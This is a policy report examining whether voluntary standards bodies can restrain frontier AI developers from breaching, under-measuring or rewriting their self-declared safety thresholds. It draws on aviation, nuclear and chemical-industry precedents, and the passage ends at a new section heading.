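# Can non-binding standards bodies restrain private developers from exceeding self-declared safety thresholds?

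## What are a non-binding standards body and a self-declared safety threshold?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of them have published a safety framework, which is a policy on severe risks that defines dangerous levels of capability and describes what the company will do when one of its models reaches one. These levels are self-declared thresholds because the company chooses them itself.

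Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon until its safeguards against that use work. Testing shows that its new model can give such help, but the safeguards aren't ready and a rival plans to launch next month. The only outside organisation involved is a standards body, which writes rules or methods for others to follow. This one has no legal power over the developer. Its staff can ask for the test results, publish an opinion or threaten to end the developer's membership, but they can't stop the release. Can such a body still change what the developer does?

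Three AI companies are now preparing something close to this arrangement. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies are modeling it on the self-regulator that oversees American brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the plan, who say the three intend to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Government requirements may come first. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, and that three proposals before Congress would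 let the government block dangerous models.

### Whom the standards address

In this report, a standard is non-binding if the body that wrote it has no legal means of enforcing it against the company concerned. Others may still be able to enforce it. For example, a government can copy the standard into its own law, and an inspector with legal powers then enforces it.

International aviation works largely in this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which governments established by treaty in 1944, manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices and addresses them to states. ICAO's 2013 working paper *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* defines a Standard as a specification whose uniform application is necessary for the safety or regularity of air navigation, and to which states "will conform". A Recommended Practice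 is only desirable, and states "will endeavour to conform" to it. A government that finds a Standard impracticable must notify ICAO of the difference under Article 38 of the treaty, so states have a legal duty either to comply or to declare that they don't. Airlines have no duty to ICAO. Interpretation and implementation are a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of state authorities, so ICAO refers people with complaints about an airline to the civil aviation authority of the country concerned.

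The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear power, has less power over governments. Its safety standards are primarily for national regulators, according to an IAEA overview (2024). They bind the agency's own work, but they bind member states only in operations that the agency assists. States can apply the standards through national regulations, according to the IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* (2022), which also describes separate, binding treaties. The British nuclear regulator, for instance, used the standards as a benchmark when it reviewed its own assessment principles, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*. A company that runs a reactor may follow an IAEA standard closely, but the national regulator is the body that can shut the reactor down.

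Industry bodies address firms directly. American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place describes INPO as a self-regulator and a not-for-profit membership company. He says that utilities pay for its services, utility chief executives sit on its board, and it helps plants meet industry-set standards that exceed legal requirements. Members help develop INPO's performance objectives and then commit to meeting them. An account of INPO in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this arrangement "self-regulation through peer review", where peer review means inspection by experts from other companies in the same field. No statute backs INPO's criteria, though the NRC regulates the same plants and has licensing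 powers.

The closest thing the AI industry has had to this kind of industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its operating board. Its mandates are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. It also aims for a "shared understanding" of thresholds, evaluations and safeguards. Its mandates don't include inspecting or punishing members, and its publications for developers aren't binding.

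The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are technical consensus bodies. Experts from national standards institutes negotiate a text until they broadly agree on it, and any organisation may then use it. An ISO/IEC standard binds nobody by itself, but it gains force when, for example, a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared international risk management standards with developers' own frameworks. They found that the standards were more systematic in justifying risk criteria and linking test results to risk, but were often abstract and changed more slowly than the technology.

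These differences limit what anyone can infer from aviation or nuclear power. ICAO and the IAEA influence companies mostly through the governments that license them. A body that frontier developers set up for themselves, without government oversight, would have to influence them directly. INPO is a closer precedent in form, but it has always operated alongside a government regulator, the NRC.

### Who sets the threshold

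In nuclear licensing, the regulator defines how much risk is acceptable and the operator has to prove that its plant stays within that limit. In the United States, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, operators must demonstrate a frequency of core damage below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one in ten thousand for each year that a reactor runs. A hundred reactors at that limit would together have about one damaged core a century. An operator needs a licence to build or run a plant, and the regulator can withdraw it later.

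This is a regulator's threshold because somebody other than the operator decides whether it has been met, and all operators in the country answer to the same authority. Both conditions also hold in Britain, where regulation relies much less on fixed figures. A British operator submits a safety case, a written argument that it has reduced the risks as low as is reasonably practicable, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation judges each case individually, which leaves a great deal of room for argument.

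With a self-declared threshold, the company itself chooses which dangerous capability to test for, designs the test, interprets the result and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they still define the thresholds.

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk is an example of a self-declared safety threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes it from Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies.

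A model reaches the threshold if it gives novices, people with no more than elementary training in a relevant field, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that would enable them to produce a known biological or chemical threat. What counts as "meaningful" is left to judgment. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the novice could get anyway, and OpenAI sets that baseline at the tools available in 2021. The fixed baseline is useful because, without it, each new model would only have to look harmless compared with the last one.

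Developers also have to test whether a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI promises "capability elicitation", which means trying to draw out the most a model can do, not only what it does when first asked. Developers cannot ethically test whether novices can build a weapon by letting them try, so they rely on substitutes. METR describes how Anthropic evaluated its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model with a public set of biology questions, tasks in which the model worked on acquiring pathogens, and uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices. Someone then has to decide what score on these substitutes corresponds to the capability in the definition. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks often leave this step implicit, along with the reasons for choosing a given threshold.

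The required safeguard is the part that costs money and time. Before OpenAI deploys a model at the High level, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must have suitable security controls while it is still developing the model. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards against the harm itself even during development. Deciding what is sufficient again takes judgment.

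OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews and approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. The thresholds are derived from these models. The group's members may be expert and conscientious, but unlike NRC officials, they work for the company whose release is at stake.

### Breach, under-measurement and rewriting

A company can get past its own threshold in three ways, which need different remedies. Suppose a developer's framework has a rule that if a model correctly answers at least 60% of a set of difficult laboratory questions, the company will not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to get around its filters.

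A developer breaches its self-declared safety threshold when it goes past it without the safeguards or halt it promised. For example, suppose a developer's new model scores 71%, which is above the threshold, and outside testers get around the model's filters in an afternoon. The developer commits a breach if it releases the model anyway because a competitor has just launched.

Under-measurement is concluding from weak or selective tests that a model has not reached the threshold when it has. This time the developer's staff test an early version of the model, allow it one attempt at each question and give it no search tool. It scores 48%, and the company announces that the model is below the threshold. With several attempts and a search tool, it would have scored 71%. The staff may have done this unintentionally, because they were short of time or did not know how much the tools would add.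 Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared included a stated intention to elicit a model's full capabilities.

Rewriting means changing the threshold, or what the company must do on reaching it, so that the planned conduct is allowed. Suppose the model again scores 71% and the filters again fail. Two weeks before the launch, the company amends its framework to require a system for monitoring users, which it already has, instead of filters that outside testers can't defeat. The release goes ahead on schedule and complies with the amended framework.

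All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates, and they should, since a threshold from 2023 may rest on a mistaken idea of how an attack would work. Legitimate updates differ from rewriting. The sign of rewriting is a connection with a planned release that the old text would have prevented, and a company will rarely document that connection.

A standards body would need different things to catch each of these. To catch a breach, it needs to see the test results and the state of the safeguards. Under-measurement is harder to catch because the test results are wrong, so the body needs access to the model and staff who can draw out more of its capabilities than the company did. Anyone who kept a copy of the old framework may be able to spot a rewrite, but a body whose only job is to check that companies follow their own policies has no grounds to object. It would need its own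 minimum standard or some say over amendments.

### What would count as restraint

A standard restrains a company if the company acts differently than it would have without the standard. Keeping a promise is not enough, because developers have other reasons to put filters on a model, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity or keeping customers. If a developer would have installed the same filters on the same day anyway, neither its framework nor any outside body has restrained it.

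Nobody can observe what a company would have done without the standard, so the evidence has to be indirect. A postponed launch is fairly good evidence of restraint if the company had already set a date, was harmed by the delay and recorded the threshold as the reason. The evidence is weaker if the model was also late for technical reasons. A company may also drop a risky project early because it expects trouble with reviewers, and this can leave no trace, so a lack of visible halts doesn't prove that a standard has no effect.

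Comparing members of a standards body with non-members doesn't reliably solve the problem because of selection effects: the two groups may have differed before anyone joined. Suppose ten careful firms have one serious incident a year each, and ten careless firms have five each. If the careful firms are keener to join a new standards body, its members will probably average fewer incidents than non-members, even if no firm changes how it works.

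| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Incidents a year | Incidents per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | 2 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Non-members | 2 | 8 | 42 | 4.2 |

Members can have fewer than half as many incidents per firm as non-members even if the standards body has achieved nothing. Following the same firms over time helps to estimate its effect. Suppose that over five years, better equipment everywhere cuts non-members' incidents by a third, from 4.2 to 2.8 per firm. Members' incidents would then probably have fallen by a third as well, from 1.8 to 1.2, without any standards body. If they actually fell to 0.9, the additional drop of 0.3 incidents per firm is a reasonable estimate of the effect of membership, provided that nothing else happened to members alone.

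In E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, NRC chair Ho Nieh credits INPO with making the industry's present level of safety possible. He may well be right, but the claim is hard to test because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, which leaves no domestic non-members for comparison. Several nuclear startups are now reluctant to join. If they stay out, they will provide a comparison group, but they will also be new companies that chose not to join, and those differences could explain any gap in safety between them and the old utilities.

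With AI developers, selection can begin earlier, when a company writes its framework. It can choose thresholds it doesn't expect to reach soon, or promise safeguards it already planned to build. A perfect record of compliance would then be weak evidence that the framework restrained the company. Cases where keeping a promise turned out to conflict with the company's interests are more informative.

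## How can a body without legal power change what a company does?

A promise conflicts with a company's interests when the company would gain by breaking it. A developer that releases a model past its own threshold may win customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. Let G stand for that gain. The developer also takes a risk: with probability q somebody finds out, and it then suffers a loss L, such as cancelled contracts or a government investigation. If it weighs nothing else, it keeps to the threshold when

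q × L > G

In a hypothetical example, a developer would gain $60 million by releasing a model early, in breach of its own safety threshold, and lose $100 million if the breach were exposed. If the chance of exposure is 0.5, the expected loss is $50 million and the developer goes ahead. If the chance is 0.8, the expected loss is $80 million and it waits. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance is 0.6. But if exposure cost only $50 million, the developer would go ahead even if exposure were certain.

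A standards body can inspect a company, which raises the chance of discovering that it has exceeded its safety threshold. The body has less control over how much the company then loses, because others, such as customers, insurers and officials, impose most of that loss. Much of its influence therefore depends on giving these groups information and a reason to use it.

### What the company stands to lose

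The body can expel a member by itself, but expulsion hurts only if membership is worth having. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) explains what makes membership valuable in voluntary environmental programmes. Some customers and investors would favour cleaner firms but can't see which firms are clean. A programme with a good reputation helps them identify these firms by letting its members use its brand. The brand is a club good, meaning that the programme can keep outsiders from using it and one member's use leaves no less for the others. In return, members mainly have to meet the programme's standards.

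A firm may be tempted to take the brand and skip the work, and if enough members do this, the brand loses its value. Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" against such firms: outside audits, disclosure of information and sanctions. Strict standards make the brand more valuable but discourage firms from joining. *Government Clubs*, by Coglianese and Nash, examines this tension in the US Environmental Protection Agency's own programmes. A brand that every firm holds also does little to distinguish the good ones, which is a problem when there are so few frontier developers. If the three companies now planning a standards body are its main members, all three will know that expelling one would badly damage the body.

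Expulsion may also hurt a firm less than club theory suggests. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* examines why chemical firms took part in a prominent industry programme, using ten years of data. The evidence better supports a wish to maintain something that benefited the industry generally than a wish for a benefit reserved for participants. An expelled firm would still enjoy a general benefit.

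Executives can put pressure on one another when a failure at one company would hurt them all. After the Three Mile Island accident, the head of Detroit Edison told other utility chiefs that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (quoted in Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). A careless executive risks losing the respect and help of colleagues. Taylor and Wolak think that financial firms had much less reason to restrain one another, because many people regard banks as essential, whereas the public could turn against nuclear power and get electricity from other sources. Government agencies also regulated the revenues of nuclear plants, so owners had little to gain from taking risks (G was small). Frontier developers set their own prices and compete for customers, so their G can be large.

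Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tested whether firms share a reputation. They took 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and measured how the share prices of other firms with chemical operations moved over the next five days. Accidents did more harm to other firms after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in India killed at least 3,000 people. The harm declined after the industry launched a self-regulatory programme, Responsible Care. The decline may reflect fading memories of Bhopal, but the results also suggest that the programme reduced the damage that accidents at member firms did to the rest of the industry. Yet earlier studies had found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members, so an industry can apparently repair its reputation without improving its conduct.

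A shared loss is also a weak deterrent for the company that causes it. Suppose a disaster costs an industry $1 billion and the company responsible bears a fifth of this. Its own loss is only $200 million. Its rivals bear the other $800 million, which gives them a reason to intervene, though lobbying and public relations may be cheaper.

Insurers can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. After Bhopal, according to a press report that Barnett and King quote, underwriters were ready to turn away any business connected with chemicals, even if it posed no hazard to the public. Treating every firm alike gives none of them a reason to be careful. Insurance restrains a company only if the insurer can tell it apart from the others. A standards body's inspections could make that possible, as they have in American nuclear power.

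Large customers can refuse to buy from companies that don't follow a standard. According to Potoski and Prakash, American car makers require their main suppliers to adopt ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management, so a supplier without the certificate risks losing the car makers' business. Governments are large customers too. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines a scheme in which AI developers would have to adopt certain security practices before they could sell to the US federal government. The scheme would cover only developers that want federal contracts, and very strict requirements might discourage them from seeking any.

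Journalists, researchers and employees can make a breach public, and the company may then lose customers, staff and its reputation. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, draw on interviews with executives of large corporations that had been through public scandals. Financial damage was not widespread, but the executives cared deeply about the publicity and saw their personal and corporate reputations as "priceless assets". L can therefore be larger than a company's accounts show. However, Potoski and Prakash point out that investors may punish a chemical firm for staying out of a programme that its competitors have joined, without rewarding it for joining. This gives firms a reason to join but little reason to do more than the minimum.

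Finally, a regulator or court can adopt the standard, and the company then risks being fined, paying damages or losing its licence. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe hard law as precise, binding obligations with a third party to interpret and apply them. Soft law is weaker in one or more of these respects. A self-declared threshold is very soft because, although it may be fairly precise, the company usually has no legal obligation to meet it and interprets the text itself. A legislature can harden it by making the promise binding, appointing someone else to judge compliance, or both. A court can have a similar effect if it treats an industry's standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

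Ayres and Braithwaite propose enforced self-regulation, which suits self-declared thresholds particularly well. Each company writes its own rules, and a public authority ratifies them and enforces them if the company fails to.

### The sanction in the background

A regulator may influence a company without using its powers. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that agencies can speak more softly when companies know that they carry "big sticks". They recommend an enforcement pyramid, and Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* gives an example. The regulator begins with persuasion. If the company doesn't respond, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, a civil penalty, prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally its revocation. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator eases off. Most cases should be resolved by persuasion because both sides know what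 could follow.

The argument assumes that company executives sometimes think only of profit and sometimes want to obey the law or do right by the public. Those who think only of profit will exploit a regulator that never punishes, but a regulator that punishes at every opportunity insults the well-meaning ones, who may then stop cooperating and look for loopholes.

Small penalties matter as much as large ones. Braithwaite notes that an agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, so stations have little reason to take its threats seriously. A standards body that can only expel members has the same problem, so it would probably also need milder penalties, such as a private warning, a published finding or a lower rating.

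The evidence for the pyramid is suggestive. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies identified a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them, including the central bank, which could take over other banks. Braithwaite admits that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved better results than the rest.

He applies the same idea to whole industries. An industry association may urge its members to cooperate because the government will intervene more heavily if they don't. AI developers are in this position now, since proposals before Congress would let the government block dangerous models. But Potoski and Prakash describe how industry programmes can reduce demand for new laws by persuading people that somebody is already dealing with the problem. A standards body that succeeded in this would weaken the threat of government intervention that had made its members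 take it seriously.

### Why a perfect record may mean little

A perfect compliance record is weak evidence of restraint if the promises were easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom make this argument about international treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars who had observed that states mostly comply with treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. Those scholars argued that states fall short mainly because a treaty is ambiguous, they lack the means to comply, or circumstances have changed, so consultation and practical help should work better than penalties.

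Downs and colleagues agree that compliance is high, but suspect that states mostly sign treaties that are easy to keep. They imagine a school district that has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75% and whose orchestras have switched to easier music. The orchestras make no more mistakes in concerts than those in a neighbouring district, so a school board member who hasn't noticed the switch concludes that rehearsals are useless.

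Judging a treaty therefore requires knowing its "depth of cooperation", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. States gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so a heavier punishment is needed to deter them. As in the inequality above, the cheat must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained. In one of their examples, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to reduce them, and each threatens to return to high tariffs for a time if the other cheats. A 5% reduction requires a threat of two periods of retaliation. A reduction of about 37% requires a threat to retaliate forever, and no threat of this kind can support a larger one. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions.

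Real treaties fit the argument fairly well. Most of the cuts in emissions of ozone-destroying gases came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it easier to retaliate against violators. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded a great deal, and its signatories broke it repeatedly. American officials knew of or suspected some of Japan's violations but did not respond effectively, so detection alone achieved little.

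The nuclear arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are exceptions, since they made large cuts without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway. They also concede that it is hard to establish how often states are really tempted to cheat. Their argument shows that a high rate of compliance can't settle whether demanding agreements need punishment, though it doesn't prove that all of them do.

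The problem is worse when companies write their own thresholds. A state has to negotiate with other states that want concessions from it, whereas a developer can draft its safety framework without negotiating with anyone. If oversight of the invented developer with L = 100 is so weak that q is only 0.1, its expected loss from a breach is $10 million. If the safeguards it promised cost at most $5 million more than those it would have built anyway, it will keep its promise every time. But the same oversight would not stop it from breaching its threshold for a release worth $60 million.

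A threshold can also become harder to honor even if its text doesn't change. While its models are far below the threshold, a company gives up almost nothing by keeping its promise. Once a profitable model reaches the threshold, G may jump, so years of compliance are weak evidence of what the company will do next. The company can avoid the conflict by under-measuring, which lowers q because outsiders see only a reassuring test result. It can also rewrite its policy to remove the promise before breaking it.

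### Do voluntary standards ever work, and is reputation enough?

The best evidence that voluntary standards can change what companies do comes from *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), which compared 3,709 American industrial facilities, 151 of them certified to ISO 14001. The certified facilities spent 11.4% of the time in violation of air pollution rules and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. After adjusting for past violations and for the kinds of facility that chose to join, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification prevented about 25 days of violation a year. Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from the adjustment, which could be wrong, although several other statistical methods also favoured the certified facilities.

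ISO 14001 had no obvious penalties for members that fell short. Potoski and Prakash suspect that the standard worked because of outside audits, and the managers and regulators they interviewed often said that audits guarded against deliberate shirking. But the facilities were also subject to binding pollution laws, and Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would work if those laws were weaker.

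Companies sometimes comply even when the inequality predicts that they won't. Braithwaite accompanied nursing home inspectors and found that for-profit homes quite often agreed to expensive improvements, even where the authorities never prosecuted. Managers said they agreed because it was the law, or because the inspector was right about what the residents needed. This sense of duty makes a breach less attractive, but relying on it in every company or for every release would be unwise. The homes were also following a legal standard written by someone else, not a voluntary one they had set themselves.

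The opposite view, that companies care enough about their reputations for publicity to restrain them, holds only if outsiders know which company is at fault and are willing to act on it. Barnett and King set out the conditions under which membership is a trustworthy sign of good conduct. Joining must be too burdensome for poor performers but benefit good performers enough that they join. Outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms, and a credible auditor, usually from outside, must check compliance. Responsible Care initially had no outside certification. King says in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that self-governance will achieve its potential only "if stakeholders reward effective programs and punish ineffective ones".

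Customers may not press AI developers to follow a standards body's rules. Most of the people at risk from a biological weapon are not choosing between AI subscriptions, and those who are may prefer the more capable model. Mitch and colleagues, who studied seven American security regimes and interviewed experts, judged that industry-led certification would give AI developers weaker incentives to take part than federal law or federal purchasing rules would. They also expected its standards to be more lenient, to avoid discouraging firms from joining. Their work concerned protecting models from theft and misuse, but the same pressures would apply to thresholds of dangerous capability.

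### Conditions for restraint

A non-binding standard is most likely to restrain a developer under these conditions:

1. The threshold requires the developer to do something costly that it would not have done anyway.
2. Outsiders have a good chance of discovering a breach, including one that weak tests have hidden.
3. Somebody is able and willing to impose a loss on the developer responsible, and not just on the industry as a whole.
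4. The expected loss exceeds the gain at the moment of release, even when a rival is about to launch.
5. The developer cannot cheaply rewrite the threshold or leave the standards body when the promise becomes inconvenient.
6. A regulator, court or legislature can step in if voluntary compliance fails.

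## Why do airlines and governments follow international aviation standards?

A Thai airline that wants to fly to Tokyo needs Japan's permission, and Japan can refuse if Thailand regulates its airlines badly. ICAO can't ground the airline or fine the Thai government. Its standards matter largely because other governments use them to decide whose aircraft to let in.

### What the law requires

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, authorizes ICAO's Council to adopt the standards and commits governments to making their rules as uniform as practicable. It sets no penalty for a government that notifies ICAO under Article 38 of a difference between its rules and a standard. ICAO's Council has noted that governments don't have to report departures from recommended practices.

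ICAO's standards are not purely voluntary for a country that wants its airlines to fly abroad. Under Article 33, other countries don't have to recognise its airworthiness certificates and pilot licences unless the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A government that falls short can still certify its own airlines, but other governments may turn them away.

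ICAO leaves enforcement against airlines to national regulators, which can fine an airline or take away its certificate. If an airline's regulator is weak, safety depends next on foreign governments, which need some way to find out that the regulator is weak.

The differences that states file with ICAO are an incomplete record of where they depart from its standards. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that just over 60% of audited states had an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO of them. Many of the others presumably depart from standards without reporting it, sometimes because nobody on their staff has compared the national rules with ICAO's.

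### How ICAO audits a government

ICAO began auditing national regulators in 1999 and has now audited 187 states. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition used for those three years, and mark each one satisfactory or not. The state's score for "effective implementation" is

satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 700 questions apply to a country and its regulator satisfies the auditors on 420, the country scores 60%. Anyone can look up and compare the results on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page. Because every question counts equally, a country can score well despite a dangerous gap, so ICAO separately flags "significant safety concerns", which need urgent correction.

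Among 159 states audited under the present system, the average score rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. ICAO's latest world average, for 2025, is 69%. ICAO also compared each state's latest audit with its previous one and reports a tendency to improve. That is true of the average, but 39 of the states compared (44%) got worse, by about 15 points on average, while 50 improved, by about 21.

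Governments are also better at passing aviation laws than at enforcing them. In 2024, states scored an average of 78% for legislation but 57% for resolving known safety problems. About 40% of states had no working procedure for imposing escalating penalties on airlines that failed to fix known deficiencies. In those countries, an airline can have little to fear from breaking the law, even if the law closely follows ICAO's standards.

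### How other governments use the results

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run its own assessments since 1992. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, these assess whether a country can oversee its airlines to ICAO standards, rather than assessing individual airlines. A country that passes is placed in Category 1, and one that fails is placed in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can't start or expand services to the United States or carry passengers under a US partner airline's flight numbers.

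The European Union can ban a single airline or all airlines certified by a particular country. Its common list of banned airlines dates from 2006 and was largely a response to a crash in January 2004, when a Flash Airlines jet crashed off Egypt, killing 148 people, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already banned the airline, but France still allowed its flights. Most airlines now on the list are there because the EU distrusts the regulator that certified them, regardless of their own safety records.

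These measures punish airlines for their governments' failings. That is unfair to a careful airline in a badly regulated country, but it gives the airline a strong reason to demand better regulation at home.

### Thailand's red flag

ICAO gave Thailand a score of 80% in 2005. When its auditors returned in January 2015, they made 572 findings, including 33 significant safety concerns, and the score fell to about 34%. In *Evaluation of the Country Portfolio of Thailand*, a review for ICAO's internal oversight office, Farice and Tayyab (2024) attribute the significant safety concerns mainly to how Thailand certified its airlines. They also criticise ICAO for auditing too seldom to catch problems in time.

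The Jakarta Post (2015) reported that ICAO informed governments on 20 March 2015, before any public announcement, and that Japan blocked new flights from Thailand within days. By the end of the month, China and South Korea had also stopped Thai airlines from adding routes or flying charters, though existing scheduled flights continued. Jittapong and Dhanananphorn (2015) reported in *China, Japan, S.Korea halt Thai air route expansion on safety concerns* that airlines had cancelled about 100 charter flights to Japan alone and had refunded or changed some 30,000 tickets.

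Young airlines suffered most because they had the fewest alternative routes. NokScoot, a long-haul budget carrier, had to shelve its first scheduled services to Japan and South Korea, according to CAPA's *NokScoot and Thai AirAsia X set back by new ICAO-driven restrictions*. Its rival Thai AirAsia X dropped a planned route. Directors of both companies told the Bangkok Post that the red flag was the main obstacle to their growth (*TAAX, NokScoot put expansion on ice*).

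Japan soon offered a temporary exemption that let six Thai carriers fly charters from 11 April to 31 May in return for regular reports on the corrective work. Thailand's aviation department drew criticism when it failed to send the reports (AIN, 2015). Japan had obtained a promise of information that ICAO could not have obtained by making the same threat.

The FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2 in December 2015. According to ch-aviation, the direct effect was small because Thai Airways had ended its loss-making American flights shortly before. But South Korea and Japan also rely on the American rating, according to Thailand's Public Relations Department (*Thailand's Aviation Safety Standard Status Has Been Upgraded*), so the downgrade affected markets that mattered more to Thai airlines. The EU reviewed the same problems that month and did not ban any Thai airline.

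| Date | Event | ICAO score |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Early audit | 80% |
| January 2015 | Audit finds 33 significant safety concerns | 34% |
| September 2017 | ICAO checks the repairs and then lifts the red flag | 41% |
| May 2019 | ICAO makes a second, broader check | 65% |
| January 2022 | ICAO changes its questions | 62% |
| August–September 2025 | Full audit | 88% |

Thailand began its reforms on 1 October 2015 by moving regulation from a department that also ran airports to a new body, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT). CAAT rewrote its rules, hired technical staff and brought in experts from a subsidiary of the British regulator. From September 2016 it made every airline that flew abroad apply for a new operating certificate. According to CAAT's *How Thailand lifts the red flag status* (2017), airlines without the new certificate on 1 September 2017 had to suspend their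 international flights. ICAO removed the red flag on 6 October.

At that point 463 of the 572 findings were still open, according to CAAT's *ICAO Effective Implementation Score of Thailand increased to 65.07% after ICVM* (2019). Thailand had concentrated on the concerns that were costing its airlines money. Its airports, which faced no comparable sanction, moved much more slowly. Of the 39 airports, Thailand certified two in 2015, none in the next six years, and seven in 2022 and 2023, according to Farice and Tayyab.

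Fear of the flag can't explain all of the improvement, because the score rose by another 24 points in the 19 months after ICAO lifted it. The American downgrade could explain this later rise, since it stayed in force until April 2025, when Thailand returned to Category 1 after resolving 36 further findings (CAAT, *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade*, 2025). But a new regulator with trained staff and its own ambitions may simply have kept making improvements.

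The score of 88% also needs some caution, because part of the gain may reflect better presentation. In a paper for a regional conference, published by ICAO (2026), Thailand says it rehearsed interviews, assembled a folder of evidence for every question and ran a command centre during the audit. More concrete evidence of change is that CAAT had suspended international flights by Nok Air, a Thai budget airline, over safety standards, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand flies high with top marks in aviation safety audit*.

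Thailand may now wait a long time for its next full audit. ICAO audits about 12 to 20 of its 193 member states a year, according to Asian Aviation's *CAAT* (2025). If every state were audited equally often, the gap between audits would be roughly ten to sixteen years. ICAO chooses partly by risk, so a country with a high score, as Thailand has now and had in 2005 (80%), can expect to wait longer.

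### Do audits prevent accidents?

The number of fatal accidents since 1999 is far below an ICAO projection that holds the accident rate at its lowest level of the previous 25 years. But aircraft, navigation equipment and training would have improved without any audits, and ICAO itself lists technology among the causes.

Fatal crashes are too rare for recent accident figures to settle the matter. ICAO counted 85 accidents in 2025, four of them fatal, or 2.2 accidents per million departures. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, or 1.32 accidents per million flights, according to TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026). The two organizations define accidents differently and cover different flights. By ICAO's count, fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from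 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people.

### The airlines' own audit

IATA has audited airlines directly since 2003. Its Operational Safety Audit examines how an airline manages areas such as flying, maintenance, cabin crew and cargo. IATA requires its members to be on the audit's register, and an airline must normally pass again every two years to stay on it. Airlines that aren't members can also take the audit.

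Airlines have a strong financial reason to pass IATA's safety audit. They often sell seats on each other's flights, and each wants to know that its partners are safe. Partners used to send their own inspectors, so a carrier with a dozen partners might face a dozen similar audits. One shared audit is cheaper for everybody, and a carrier that falls off the register of audited airlines risks losing partners as well as its IATA membership.

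According to IATA, airlines on the register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2018, while unaudited airlines had 2.16, or 2.2 times as many. The audits may not have caused this difference. In the invented example of ten careful and ten careless firms, non-members had 2.3 times as many incidents as members even though the standards body had achieved nothing.

Selection very likely affects IATA's comparison of airlines on and off the audit register. International airlines with newer aircraft, rich home markets and competent regulators are the most likely to want the audit and to pass it. Many airlines off the register fly older or smaller aircraft into poorly equipped airports. Following the same airlines before and after they joined would be fairer but would need many years of data, because at these rates even an airline with half a million flights a year would expect only about one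 accident every one to two years. The audit may well have prevented accidents, but IATA's comparison can't show how many.

### An 83% fall in risk

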